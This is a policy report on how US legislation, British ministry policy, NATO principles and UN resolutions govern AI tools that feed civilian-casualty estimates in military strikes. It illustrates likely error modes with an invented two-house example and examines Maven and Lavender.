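Horowitz and Nguyen are both relatively optimistic, but with reservations. Nguyen writes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, so the missing test methods matter. Horowitz questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and argues that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

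### Who sets the limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, raised the question of whether a supplier can impose limits that the government has not. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon order for a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and in early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Klare reported in September that the dispute was in federal court. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, observed that NSPM-11 supports the government's position and welcomes AI companies only if they comply with the Pentagon's demands. Agencies must, as far as the law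 permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen notes that nobody has settled whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the limits. Neither of the limits Anthropic defended concerned casualty estimates, so the company was never much of a safeguard for them. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a supplier's terms add nothing to what the law and Pentagon policies already require of the people who make the estimate.

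## What the 2027 defence bill would require

Congress could replace the lost clause on casualty estimates with a statute, which a president could not rescind by memorandum. It would most likely do so through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets the Pentagon's policy and authorises its spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal 2027 on 8 December 2026.

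The bill had not become law a day later. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported its release but no vote, and the House's copy left the bill number blank. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers released separate versions, so the wording may have changed after that date. Anyone citing the bill should first check whether the president has signed it.

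### What is in the negotiated text

The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover buying equipment, and research and testing. Only one of their headings, Section 234, names artificial intelligence. That section covers a trial of software that checks how well the data in AI systems is protected, and has no obvious connection with casualty estimates. Section 217, on a repository and regional hubs for test and evaluation, might eventually give reviewers somewhere to ask for test records.

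The armed services committees had put their main AI rules in later titles of their June drafts. It is unconfirmed whether the negotiators kept those rules, and in what words. The drafts are still relevant because the negotiators worked from them. The Senate committee describes the negotiated text as a product of its own bill and the version that the House passed on 22 July.

The data-protection trial and the test repository were Sections 230 and 215 in the House committee's draft but have since been renumbered, so it is safer to search for surviving provisions by heading, or by phrases such as "use of force", than by section number. At least one relevant provision seems to have been dropped. Section 231 of the House draft would have set up a trial of technologies for proving which human authorised a "consequential action". The negotiated Title II has no such heading, though the negotiators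 may have moved the provision to a later title.

The negotiated bill also has an intelligence division, Division F, which was in neither committee's draft. Any rule on AI-generated intelligence analysis would most likely be there, but no such rule is confirmed. The closest match in the drafts was in the Senate committee's defence provisions, under the heading "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs". The heading suggests a duty to show which sources an AI output came from. Such a duty would help readers check a report, but would not itself require a warning that no human analyst had worked on it.

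### Where the provisions came from

*S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is the Senate committee's draft, and the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the House committee's. The sections below bear most closely on estimates of civilian harm.

| Section of the June draft | Subject | Possible use to a reviewer of an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Senate 1647 | Autonomous weapons and AI: human responsibility, tiers of risk, realistic testing, an incident repository | Test records and a history of failures |
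| Senate 1650 | Sourcing for AI outputs | Where an occupancy figure came from |
| Senate 1652 | A "functional bill of materials" for AI | Whether a larger program has an AI feature inside it |
| Senate 1653 | Human oversight of the use of force, through the chain of command | Who decided |
| Senate 1046 | Progress in carrying out the civilian harm instruction | Whether anyone still carries it out |
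| Senate 1048 | Oversight of the rules of engagement | Possibly, whether a casualty cut-off value exists |
| House 1524 | Extending Directive 3000.09 to systems that materially influence the use of force | Testing and review of estimation tools |
| House 1502 | Reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Known faults in a tool |

No heading in the Senate draft mentions collateral damage or estimates of civilian casualties. Section 745 would require an annual "combat casualty estimation report", but this almost certainly concerns wounded troops, since the section is among the health-care provisions.

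The Senate's wording on human responsibility came from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The draft, as quoted in Arms Control Today, would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The same provisions would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase already in Directive 3000.09.

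The House provision started earlier. Its heading appears as Section 1513 in a list of proposals by the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cyber and information technology, so it was part of the text that the full committee began with, not a late amendment by one member. That may have improved its chances in the negotiations, though many provisions that start this way are dropped at that stage.

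Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after disputes about the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers. Parts of the House draft fit that interpretation well, such as the sections that would have required a report on the investigation into civilian harm at the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and the publication of an inspector general's findings on certain targeting operations. Unlike those sections, which concern particular past events, the AI sections would set rules for later ones.

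The fiscal 2026 defence act, already in force, contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, by the Institute for Law & AI's count. One requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, which could include a model that counts people in houses. Another, Section 1061, requires the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to Congress, with the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. This reporting rule does little to regulate civilian harm estimates, because the directive doesn't cover the tools that produce them and so they need no waiver.

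### Would an AI-supplied occupancy figure be covered?

In the invented example, an AI tool that supplies the daytime figure for House A might report two people when 16 are there, which would make the casualty estimate 2 instead of 13. The 2024 framework specifically named this task. The drafts use more general wording, some of which fits the task much better than the rest.

Kelly's phrase gives the commander the decision but doesn't require anyone to have checked the estimate of civilian harm. A commander who reads "2", considers the military advantage and orders the attack has exercised human responsibility over the use of force in any ordinary sense, even if nobody checked the number. The section on the chain of command doesn't require a check either. It would help to establish who was answerable for the strike, which matters, but only after an attack based on the unchecked number had done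 harm.

The testing duty in Section 1647 is more promising, if an estimation tool counts as one of the AI capabilities it covers. Its effect would then depend largely on how the Pentagon drew the tiers of risk. A tool that counts people would probably rank near the bottom if the tiers were based on how independently a system acts, because it only produces a number, but it would belong near the top if they were based on how far an output can change the use of force. The section's heading also refers to "acquisition", and a rule about buying AI might not apply to a tool that a unit wrote for itself, or to a feature that a supplier added later to a program already in service.

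House Section 1524 has the best wording for covering AI used to estimate civilian harm. It would extend Directive 3000.09 beyond weapons to systems that materially influence the use of force, including those used for weaponeering, which means choosing a munition and how to employ it. Weaponeering alone probably wouldn't cover the occupancy figure, which analysts need only if the choice of weapon hasn't kept the houses outside the expected damage area. The argument for covering that figure therefore has to rest on "materially influence".

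That argument is strong for House A. If House B is unchanged, the estimate stays within the cut-off value of 5 with up to six people in House A by day. With seven, the estimate rounds up to 6 and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense. One person more or less can therefore determine who approves the strike, and few influences short of choosing the target seem more material.

If all 16 people were in House B instead, with two in House A, the daytime estimate would be 4, still within the cut-off. Someone could therefore argue that the tool had no material influence on that strike and needed no testing. But staff would then have to finish the estimate, with correct figures, before they knew whether the rule applied to the tool that supplied them. It is more sensible to judge influence by what the tool's output could change in normal use. A good definition would say so expressly, and it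 would be worth checking for that wording in whatever Congress enacts.

A harder case is an occupancy table that a laboratory produced with AI months earlier. The analyst looks up a figure in what seems to be an ordinary table, and no AI system is running at that point, but AI influences the estimate exactly as it did in the previous case. It is doubtful whether the law would treat the table as a "system". The Senate's provisions on sourcing and on listing AI components could therefore be more useful here than its provisions on human responsibility, because the analyst might at least learn from them that a model had produced the figure.

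Even a definition that clearly covered the tool would not bind units as soon as the bill was signed. Judging by their headings, Sections 1647 and 1524 both work by having the Pentagon write or update a policy. There would be a gap between the law and the policy, as there was after NSPM-11, and anyone reviewing a strike during that gap would have to say which of the two was in force.

### Incident repositories

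Both drafts would create some system for recording AI failures. This could be valuable for estimates of civilian harm because many headquarters may use the same tool. If one unit finds that the tool misses children indoors, the others need to know before their next strike, and they would not find this in their own records.

The two proposals seem designed for different kinds of failure. House Section 1502 groups incidents with vulnerabilities, and the sections around it in the draft cover data recovery, cyber security and the disclosure of software flaws by contractors. A program built on that model would be good at recording that an intruder had altered the occupancy data, but it might not record the failure in House A, where nobody attacked the tool and the software worked as its designers intended. The Senate's repository would be part of a section on weapons and AI policy, so there is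 a stronger case for including harmful errors in ordinary use.

The definition of an "incident" is therefore the first thing to check. A definition limited to malfunctions would leave out most bad estimates, and one limited to actual harm would leave out near misses, such as when an analyst notices a school bus outside House A and corrects the figure by hand. Near misses probably take less work to investigate, since somebody has already found the error, and they provide evidence without anyone having died. They are also easy to overlook, because the file looks normal once the analyst has entered the right number.

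To be of much use to another unit, an entry about a wrong estimate would need to record which version of the tool was running, what information it had, what estimate it gave, what the correct figure was, and whether the error changed the approval level or the time of the attack. Much of this would be secret, but this could still work if the tool's users and the inspectors who audit them have the clearance to read the entries.

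An empty repository would be weak evidence that the tool works, because it could also mean that nobody went back after a strike to find out how many people had been in the house.

### Three standards from separate bills

Several senators introduced their own AI bills in 2026. Three of these bills contain standards that a reviewer could apply to an estimation tool, though none is law.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal would require an error rate no worse than that of trained humans. Comparing tools with people is a major strength of this standard, because people also miscount, and banning every tool that errs would leave analysts with regional tables that may err more. But the result depends heavily on which people the tool is compared with. An analyst who relies on the table would estimate that House A holds two people on a weekday morning, when it actually holds 16. A tool that also estimates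 two would pass, because it does no worse than that analyst.

Two tools can also have the same overall error rate but miss different people, which changes the casualty estimate. In the night example, each house holds eight people and the estimate is 7. If one tool misses everyone in House A and another misses everyone in House B, both miss eight of the 16 people, but the first produces an estimate of 1 and the second an estimate of 6. To make the standard work, the comparison would have to measure errors in the final casualty estimate as well as in the count, and treat an undercount as more serious than an overcount.

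Senator Adam Schiff's standard, which calls for tests with a realistic civilian presence, addresses a different weakness. A developer could get excellent results on a range with empty buildings, or with soldiers standing in the open, and learn nothing about families asleep indoors. Realistic tests should include homes whose occupants don't match the typical pattern for that kind of building, as with the childminder in House A. A reviewer can check this without statistical training by asking who was in the test houses and at what hours.

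The third comes from the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, three days before the White House rescinded the 2024 framework. The bill would require extra review of uncertain outputs. A sensible trigger would be a range that includes a figure high enough to change who must approve the strike. In the example, if the tool reports "between two and nine people" in House A by day, someone should check the estimate before the analyst writes down 2, because the range includes seven, the number at which the decision moves to the Secretary of Defense. A range of two to five would be less urgent, because it stays below that number.

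Gillibrand's standard would miss a wrong estimate that the tool presents as certain. If the tool reports two people and gives no range, or a very narrow one, the review never happens. The standard therefore works only for tools whose stated uncertainty has been shown to be reliable, which requires something like Schiff's tests. Its practical advantage is that it would leave a record for each strike, whereas an error rate or a realistic test describes the tool in general and may be a year old by the time of the strike.

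### Detailed statute or Pentagon discretion

In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress urges Congress to use the 2027 defence bill to protect safety, ethics and legal obligations in the Pentagon's AI work. Wilbanks and Chappell find in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) that members of Congress are taking steps but that important gaps remain in protecting civilians.

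The best argument for a statute is recent experience. One president ended another's rule on estimates with only a memorandum, and the government auditors' October report suggests that leaving the matter to departmental policy also causes problems. Congress also has ways of making officials respond that a White House framework lacks. For example, Section 1533 of the Senate draft would withhold a quarter of one Pentagon office's travel money until an unrelated missile defence report arrived, a small penalty that officials who travel would notice.

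There are also serious arguments for discretion. General definitions cover things that nobody meant to regulate. A weather forecast that shows cloud over the target materially influences the use of force, and so does a digital map. If all such software needed the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons, senior officials would have less time to review the tools most likely to get people killed. If the definition is narrow, developers can redesign a product to fall outside it. An error limit that is demanding for 2026 models may be far too lax for 2028 models, although Congress could revise it in the annual defence bill.

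Regulating only AI could encourage the use of worse estimates. If an AI count needs months of testing and a census table needs none, a busy headquarters will use the table, even when the AI count would better protect the people in House A. Slotkin's comparison with humans partly addresses this, because it measures whether the tool improves on what analysts would otherwise do. Requiring evidence for every occupancy figure, however it was produced, would be better, but none of these proposals does that.

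The case for a statute seems stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. Congress is well placed to name casualty estimates as a covered use, require testing before use and records afterwards, and insist on being told about failures. These requirements will not go out of date quickly. The Pentagon is better placed to set error limits and test methods for each kind of tool, and to change them when the tools change. The Senate committee's borrowed phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not work very well as either kind of rule. It would be harder to remove from a statute than from a directive, but it would still leave unclear whether anyone had to question the estimate of two people in House A.

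## Rules outside the United States

No other government seems to have published a rule like the 2024 framework's clause on casualty estimates. Other governments' rules cover this use of AI, if at all, only in broader terms. The law of war binds states, but it has no provisions specific to AI. Defence ministries have AI policies that bind their own staff, but they can change those policies themselves. Declarations and United Nations resolutions on military AI create no legal duties, though a government that has endorsed one may find it awkward to ignore. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts systems exclusively for military use.

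### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, is probably the most useful text for a reviewer. It binds the ministry's staff and applies to suppliers through their contracts. The ministry's examples of AI that the directive covers include software that recognises objects in surveillance imagery, and decision-support tools such as those that develop courses of action. A tool that counts the people in House A from drone video fits the first example well.

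JSP 936 does not mention damage or casualty estimates. The ministry chose not to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it considered that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. The 2024 framework, by contrast, specifically named the task of making these estimates. The British approach avoids arguments about whether a tool "determines" an estimate, but a reviewer has to work out from general duties which requirements applied to a particular tool.

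Those duties are compulsory where the ministry writes "must" and recommended where it writes "should". This difference matters a good deal for an occupancy figure.

| Duty under JSP 936 | Status |
|---|---|
| State that AI helped to produce a document, image or other product | Compulsory |
| Test the AI across its approved conditions of use, including realistic edge cases | Compulsory |
| Retest old and new behaviour after an update | Compulsory |
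| Monitor performance in use | Compulsory |
| Identify other sources of information where AI advises an operator | Recommended |
| Have a subject expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions | Recommended |

The labelling duty in JSP 936 would cover the AI-made occupancy table. The table counts as a product, so it must carry a statement that AI helped to make it. The American defence bill drafts leave the table's status unclear.

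The testing duty is also fairly demanding. The ministry must define the conditions in which a tool works acceptably and check during use that it stays within them. If those conditions include family homes on weekday mornings, a house full of a neighbour's children is surely a realistic edge case. The British rules are weakest on expert checking. The 2024 framework required trained people to oversee estimates, but British staff need only set out where people are involved in using a system and who is accountable for it, which they could do without anyone questioning the figure of two for House A.

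### Approval, and how far Britain has got

Each use of AI must have an ethical risk rating, which determines who approves it. Uses rated severe or critical go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Uses rated major go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. The organisation that wants the tool approves lower-risk uses itself. These approvals cover only the use of the tool, and someone must still approve each strike.

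The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. That assumption could hide the error in House A. Suppose the safeguard is an analyst who checks the tool's count. The tool may get a low rating because the analyst is supposed to notice that the count omits 14 people, but the analyst can only check it against a table that also lists two. A reviewer should ask for evidence that the safeguard works, as well as for the rating.

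Ministry policy also singles out "AI in kinetic effects". It is unclear whether that phrase includes an estimate made before a strike. Elsewhere in the directive, the ministry refers to systems that "achieve kinetic effect", which sounds more like weapons.

Each major British defence organisation must appoint a responsible AI senior officer, who must be satisfied that any foreign AI or related data meets British policy, even if an ally has already approved its own tool. This check became more important in June 2026, when the 2024 framework's conditions stopped applying to American estimation tools.

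The directive has some means of enforcement. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must stop using it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Each organisation's board must also submit a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. But the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the senior officers' statements, describes implementation as "at a formative stage". It also explains that these officers do not test or certify systems, so a satisfactory yearly statement is poor evidence that anyone tested a particular tool.

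In 2024 the ministry called JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" and told organisations that could not yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they would. If a tool falls short, the reviewer should ask to see that plan. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026 and there may be a newer edition.

The UK Ministry of Defence's ethics advisers discussed decision-support systems in December 2025. Their *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a presentation by Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on Blanchard and Bruun (2025), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. He argued that a wrong output causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct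 or disregard the output. The argument is sound but incomplete, because an analyst with no other source of information about House A has no basis for challenging the tool's output. It is therefore unfortunate that JSP 936 only recommends identifying other sources.

In the discussion that followed, the panel heard that AI used before the targeting decision can have an "invisible" but significant influence on it. The panel also heard that future doctrine could cover how to track the many small steps that AI had informed and how people had checked them. An occupancy figure is an example of such a step. This tracking may soon be needed more, since Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* describes a four-year deal with 26 companies, announced in January 2026, to develop decision-support tools. Critics quoted in the article expect faster targeting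 to kill more civilians.

### NATO's principles

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation (NATO, 2022). They apply to AI applications that NATO and its members develop or consider deploying, whether or not these are weapons. The principles therefore cover tools that estimate civilian harm, but they contain no separate rule for decision support and do not mention casualty estimates.

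Some of NATO's wording closely resembles the American rule. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, quotes NATO's standard as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase that also appears in the Pentagon's 2020 principles. NATO's reliability principle, like the Pentagon's, calls for testing and assurance within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. Someone reviewing an American estimate of civilian harm for a NATO operation after June 2026 could cite both sets of commitments, although neither specifies what happens to a unit that ignores them.

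NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board helps members put the principles into practice. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in 2024 that the board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which could eventually give reviewers firmer criteria to check. NATO describes the board as a forum, and there is no sign that it can order a member to stop using a tool. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 listed accountability in human-machine teaming among the issues that deserved attention, so the allies evidently did not think the principles had settled that issue.

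### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. It is not legally binding. Defense and Munitions reported that 47 states had endorsed it by November 2023. The same report described military AI as including decision-support systems. The current number of endorsers is unconfirmed.

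The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the international text closest to the lost American clause. States that endorse it undertake to rigorously test and assure military AI within its well-defined uses and throughout its life. They also undertake to train users to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. An endorsing state should therefore have test records for any tool that supplies occupancy figures. But the declaration doesn't mention damage or casualty estimates, and it has no inspectors or penalties. The Trump administration does not appear to have publicly withdrawn American support for it, though its votes and absences elsewhere suggest little enthusiasm.

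The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in February 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed a non-binding declaration, and the United States and China both declined (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*).

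Digital Pakistan names Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the supporters. It describes 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear command structures, risk assessment and training. The principles on risk assessment and training could apply to a tool that estimates civilian harm, but no known clause covers such estimates.

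The countries that stayed out had different reasons. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe for some countries' hesitation. An analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* thought the United States wanted to avoid transparency constraints, while China found terms such as "responsible use" too vague and feared the framework would entrench Western dominance. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because two armies could both endorse "responsible use" but disagree about whether someone must check a casualty estimate.

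### United Nations resolutions

South Korea and the Netherlands have led a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in each of the past three years. The first, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and the systems it enables. That would include an estimation tool from its design onwards, but the resolution creates no new test or record for such tools. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

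In a 2024 UN committee vote, 165 states, including the United States, supported the resolution, and only North Korea and Russia opposed it. A year later, the United States joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against the second resolution, which passed the full Assembly by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Arms Control Today reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

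The 2025 resolution set up three days of informal talks, held in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), participants discussed AI decision-support systems and proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus on the proposals, and Russia opposed any binding measures.

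On 30 October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee adopted the third resolution with 171 votes in favour. According to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The result in the full Assembly and the American vote in committee are unconfirmed.

Separate United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have run much longer. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed in November to work on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules. Even a strong treaty on those weapons might not cover tools that estimate civilian harm.

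### The Red Cross and the dispute over Article 36

The International Committee of the Red Cross promotes the law of war but cannot make it. In a 2019 paper, it argued that AI decision-support systems could help people comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians by collecting and analysing information faster and more widely. It also warned that relying too heavily on their output could lead to worse decisions and more harm. It holds that AI should support, not replace, human judgment in decisions about the use of force. It has asked for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those designed to target people, but these rules would not cover software that only produces an estimate.

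Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) sets stricter conditions. It calls for a moratorium until systems that contribute to the use of force operate at a speed and scale within their users' cognitive capacities and no longer use unreliable data, among other conditions. The data condition is especially relevant to casualty estimates because occupancy figures easily go out of date.

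Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already binds the states that have joined the treaty, including Britain but not the United States. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol does not define those words, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover software that only informs a strike.

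On a narrow reading, the rules cover things that cause damage and the ways forces use them. An estimation tool is then more like a map or binoculars. Its output is a number, which the law could not sensibly prohibit.

Those who read the article more broadly reply that "means or method" must add something to "weapon". If an army's standard procedure uses an AI count to decide who approves a strike, the count is arguably part of its method of attack. A review before adoption could also catch a tool that regularly misses children indoors, whereas a lawyer advising on a single strike sees only the number. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews treats the article's scope as very broad, though it predates tools of this kind.

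The broad reading is fairly convincing for software that picks targets and passes them almost directly to a weapon. It is harder to defend for a tool that counts people in neighbouring houses and leaves the rest to an analyst. A state can avoid the dispute by reviewing such tools voluntarily. JSP 936 makes this easier because it requires developers to analyse how people and AI divide the work, partly to provide evidence for legal reviews. But a legal review does not test performance, so a lawyer could correctly find that nothing prohibits the tool and still not know how often it miscounts.

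The duty to take feasible precautions applies to the estimate whichever reading of Article 36 is right, so it is usually a safer basis for a reviewer's objection than that article. But it is hard to enforce through criminal law. The protocol makes it a grave breach to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, and a commander whose screen showed two people in House A could say they knew of only two.

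### The instruments compared

| Instrument and status | Testing | Oversight | Labelling | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I: binding on its parties | No AI test; Article 36 legal review, if it covers the tool | Planners and commanders must take feasible precautions | None | State responsibility; prosecution of grave breaches |
| JSP 936: ministry policy | Compulsory and detailed | Accountable people compulsory; expert checks recommended | Compulsory for products made with AI | Withdrawal from use; yearly internal statements |
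| NATO principles: alliance policy | General commitment | Judgment, care and human responsibility | No specific duty; general traceability | Left largely to members |
| Political Declaration: political commitment | Rigorous testing within defined uses | Trained users; senior oversight of high-consequence uses | None | None |
| REAIM 2026 declaration: political commitment | Risk assessment | Human responsibility and training | None known | None |
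| General Assembly resolutions: recommendations | No specific duty | No specific duty | None known | None |

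## Where AI enters the estimate and how its errors show

Most rules that call for testing do not specify which part of a casualty estimate is likely to go wrong. Based on public information, AI tools mainly supply single inputs, such as a label on a building or a count of people, and analysts or older programs do the rest of the estimate. A worksheet with a wrong input still looks normal, so a reviewer has to know which inputs came from AI and what a bad one looks like.

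### What the Maven Smart System does

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, a map-based program for intelligence and targeting that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Breaking Defense (2025) distinguishes this system, which analyses many kinds of intelligence, from NGA Maven, an imagery analysis tool. A reviewer who finds only "Maven" in a strike file should ask which of the two the analyst used.

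The fullest public account is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. In 2024, American forces in the Middle East fed the system data from 179 sources, and in 2026 they used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video, and the user sees a yellow box around each one. The software can largely automate counts of people or vehicles in an image, but analysts are still responsible for checking its labels. A user can then pick a target, see a ranked list of aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and order the strike from the same screen.

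The system gained large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in late 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and review damage reports after an attack. CSIS describes one tool that lets users analyse documents they upload. Anthropic's Claude was the first model behind these tools, but other models may replace it because of the Pentagon's dispute with the company. A test of Claude's summaries would be weak evidence about another model's summaries, so the file should record which model was running.

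Palantir's documents list six main capabilities, none of them called a collateral damage estimate. The list is not exhaustive, and "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" could include one. It is unconfirmed whether the system calculates civilian casualties or only provides information to the people who do.

Palantir has other tools that deal more directly with civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration of the company's Collateral Concern Check, which searches within a radius the user sets around a proposed target for entries on the no-strike list and any other lists the user chooses. If the radius was small or the lists were old, finding nothing is weak evidence that the area is clear, and the magazine notes that no-strike data can be out of date. The US Air Force uses a second program, Target Workbench,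 which has optional AI that flags nearby civilians for the user to confirm or reject.

### Errors at each step

The estimate starts with identifying the target, and the worst kind of error occurs at this step. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study from the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, drew on analysis of about 2,000 real incidents. In about half of the cases in Afghanistan, forces attacked civilians they had mistaken for a military target. An image-recognition model that misclassifies flour sacks as ammunition could cause the same error at the bakery, and the estimate would leave out all 20 people inside. A tracker can also lose a fighter's car in traffic and start following a similar one with a family in it.

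The next step is to classify the neighbouring buildings. If the software labels a home as a warehouse, the estimate uses a warehouse's occupancy, which is probably close to zero at night. Lewis and Ilachinski give the example of a warehouse that has become a religious centre since the records were last updated. The opposite error, such as treating an abandoned school as still in use, makes the estimate too high.

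Counting people from the air has a more predictable bias, because a camera records only those who are outdoors. A tool could correctly count everyone visible around House A and still miss the family asleep inside. It can also overcount, for instance if two drones film the same man or he goes in and comes out again. Overcounts can endanger civilians too, because if a tool counts too many people by day, a night attack may look safer for them.

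Software combines many such observations to infer daily patterns. CSIS cites a former technology chief for Maven who said that language models can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. This could improve on a regional table, but only if the observations cover the right hours. Lewis and Ilachinski warn that civilian activity may not be visible while analysts are watching, and that these assessments tend to record where threats are but not where civilians are. More computing does not fix that, because an AI tool that learns from a week of night-time video will not detect the childminder.

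Comparing options affects which estimates a commander sees, though it does not change the estimate for any one weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, users compare aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel. On those criteria alone, a jet that arrives four minutes sooner with a larger bomb could rank above one with a smaller bomb that would leave nearby houses standing. The casualty estimate for the larger bomb might be quite accurate, but nobody would have looked at the less harmful option.

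A language model that summarizes 40 reports might undercount civilians by dropping the one report that mentions displaced families in House A, or overcount them by treating one family as two because two reports spell its name differently. These errors are hard to spot because the summary still reads well, and they may become harder to spot as models pick up an agency's writing style. MeriTalk (2025) quotes the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as saying that the agency was starting to train models on its own past reporting.

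| Task | In use or proposed | Likely error in the civilian estimate | What a reviewer might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | In use | Too low if civilians pass for fighters | The label rests on one image, with no record of a check |
| Classifying buildings | Reportedly in use in Israel to find targets; unconfirmed for neighbouring buildings | Too low if a home passes for a store | Newer imagery shows laundry, parked cars or a playground |
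| Counting people | In use; unconfirmed as an input to casualty estimates | Too low indoors; too high if the tool counts someone twice | A count of zero for an intact house |
| Inferring daily patterns | Reportedly done by district in Gaza; house by house, mostly proposed | Too low where displaced people gather; too high where people have fled | Every house of the same size has the same number of people |
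| Comparing options | In use | None, but a less harmful option may be missing | The ranking has no column for civilian harm |
| Summarising reports | In use; unconfirmed for civilian presence | Either way | A statement about who lives there has no date or source |

### Lavender and the count of residents in Gaza

Israel's air campaign in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 is probably the best-documented case of automated estimates going wrong. A tool called Lavender helped to choose people as targets, and a separate, much cruder model estimated how many civilians were in the building with them.

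+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems. They described software, called Lavender, that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members and looked for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit describes a similar machine and lists features such as changing phones every few months. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. That number depended on where officers set the threshold, and one officer said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets.

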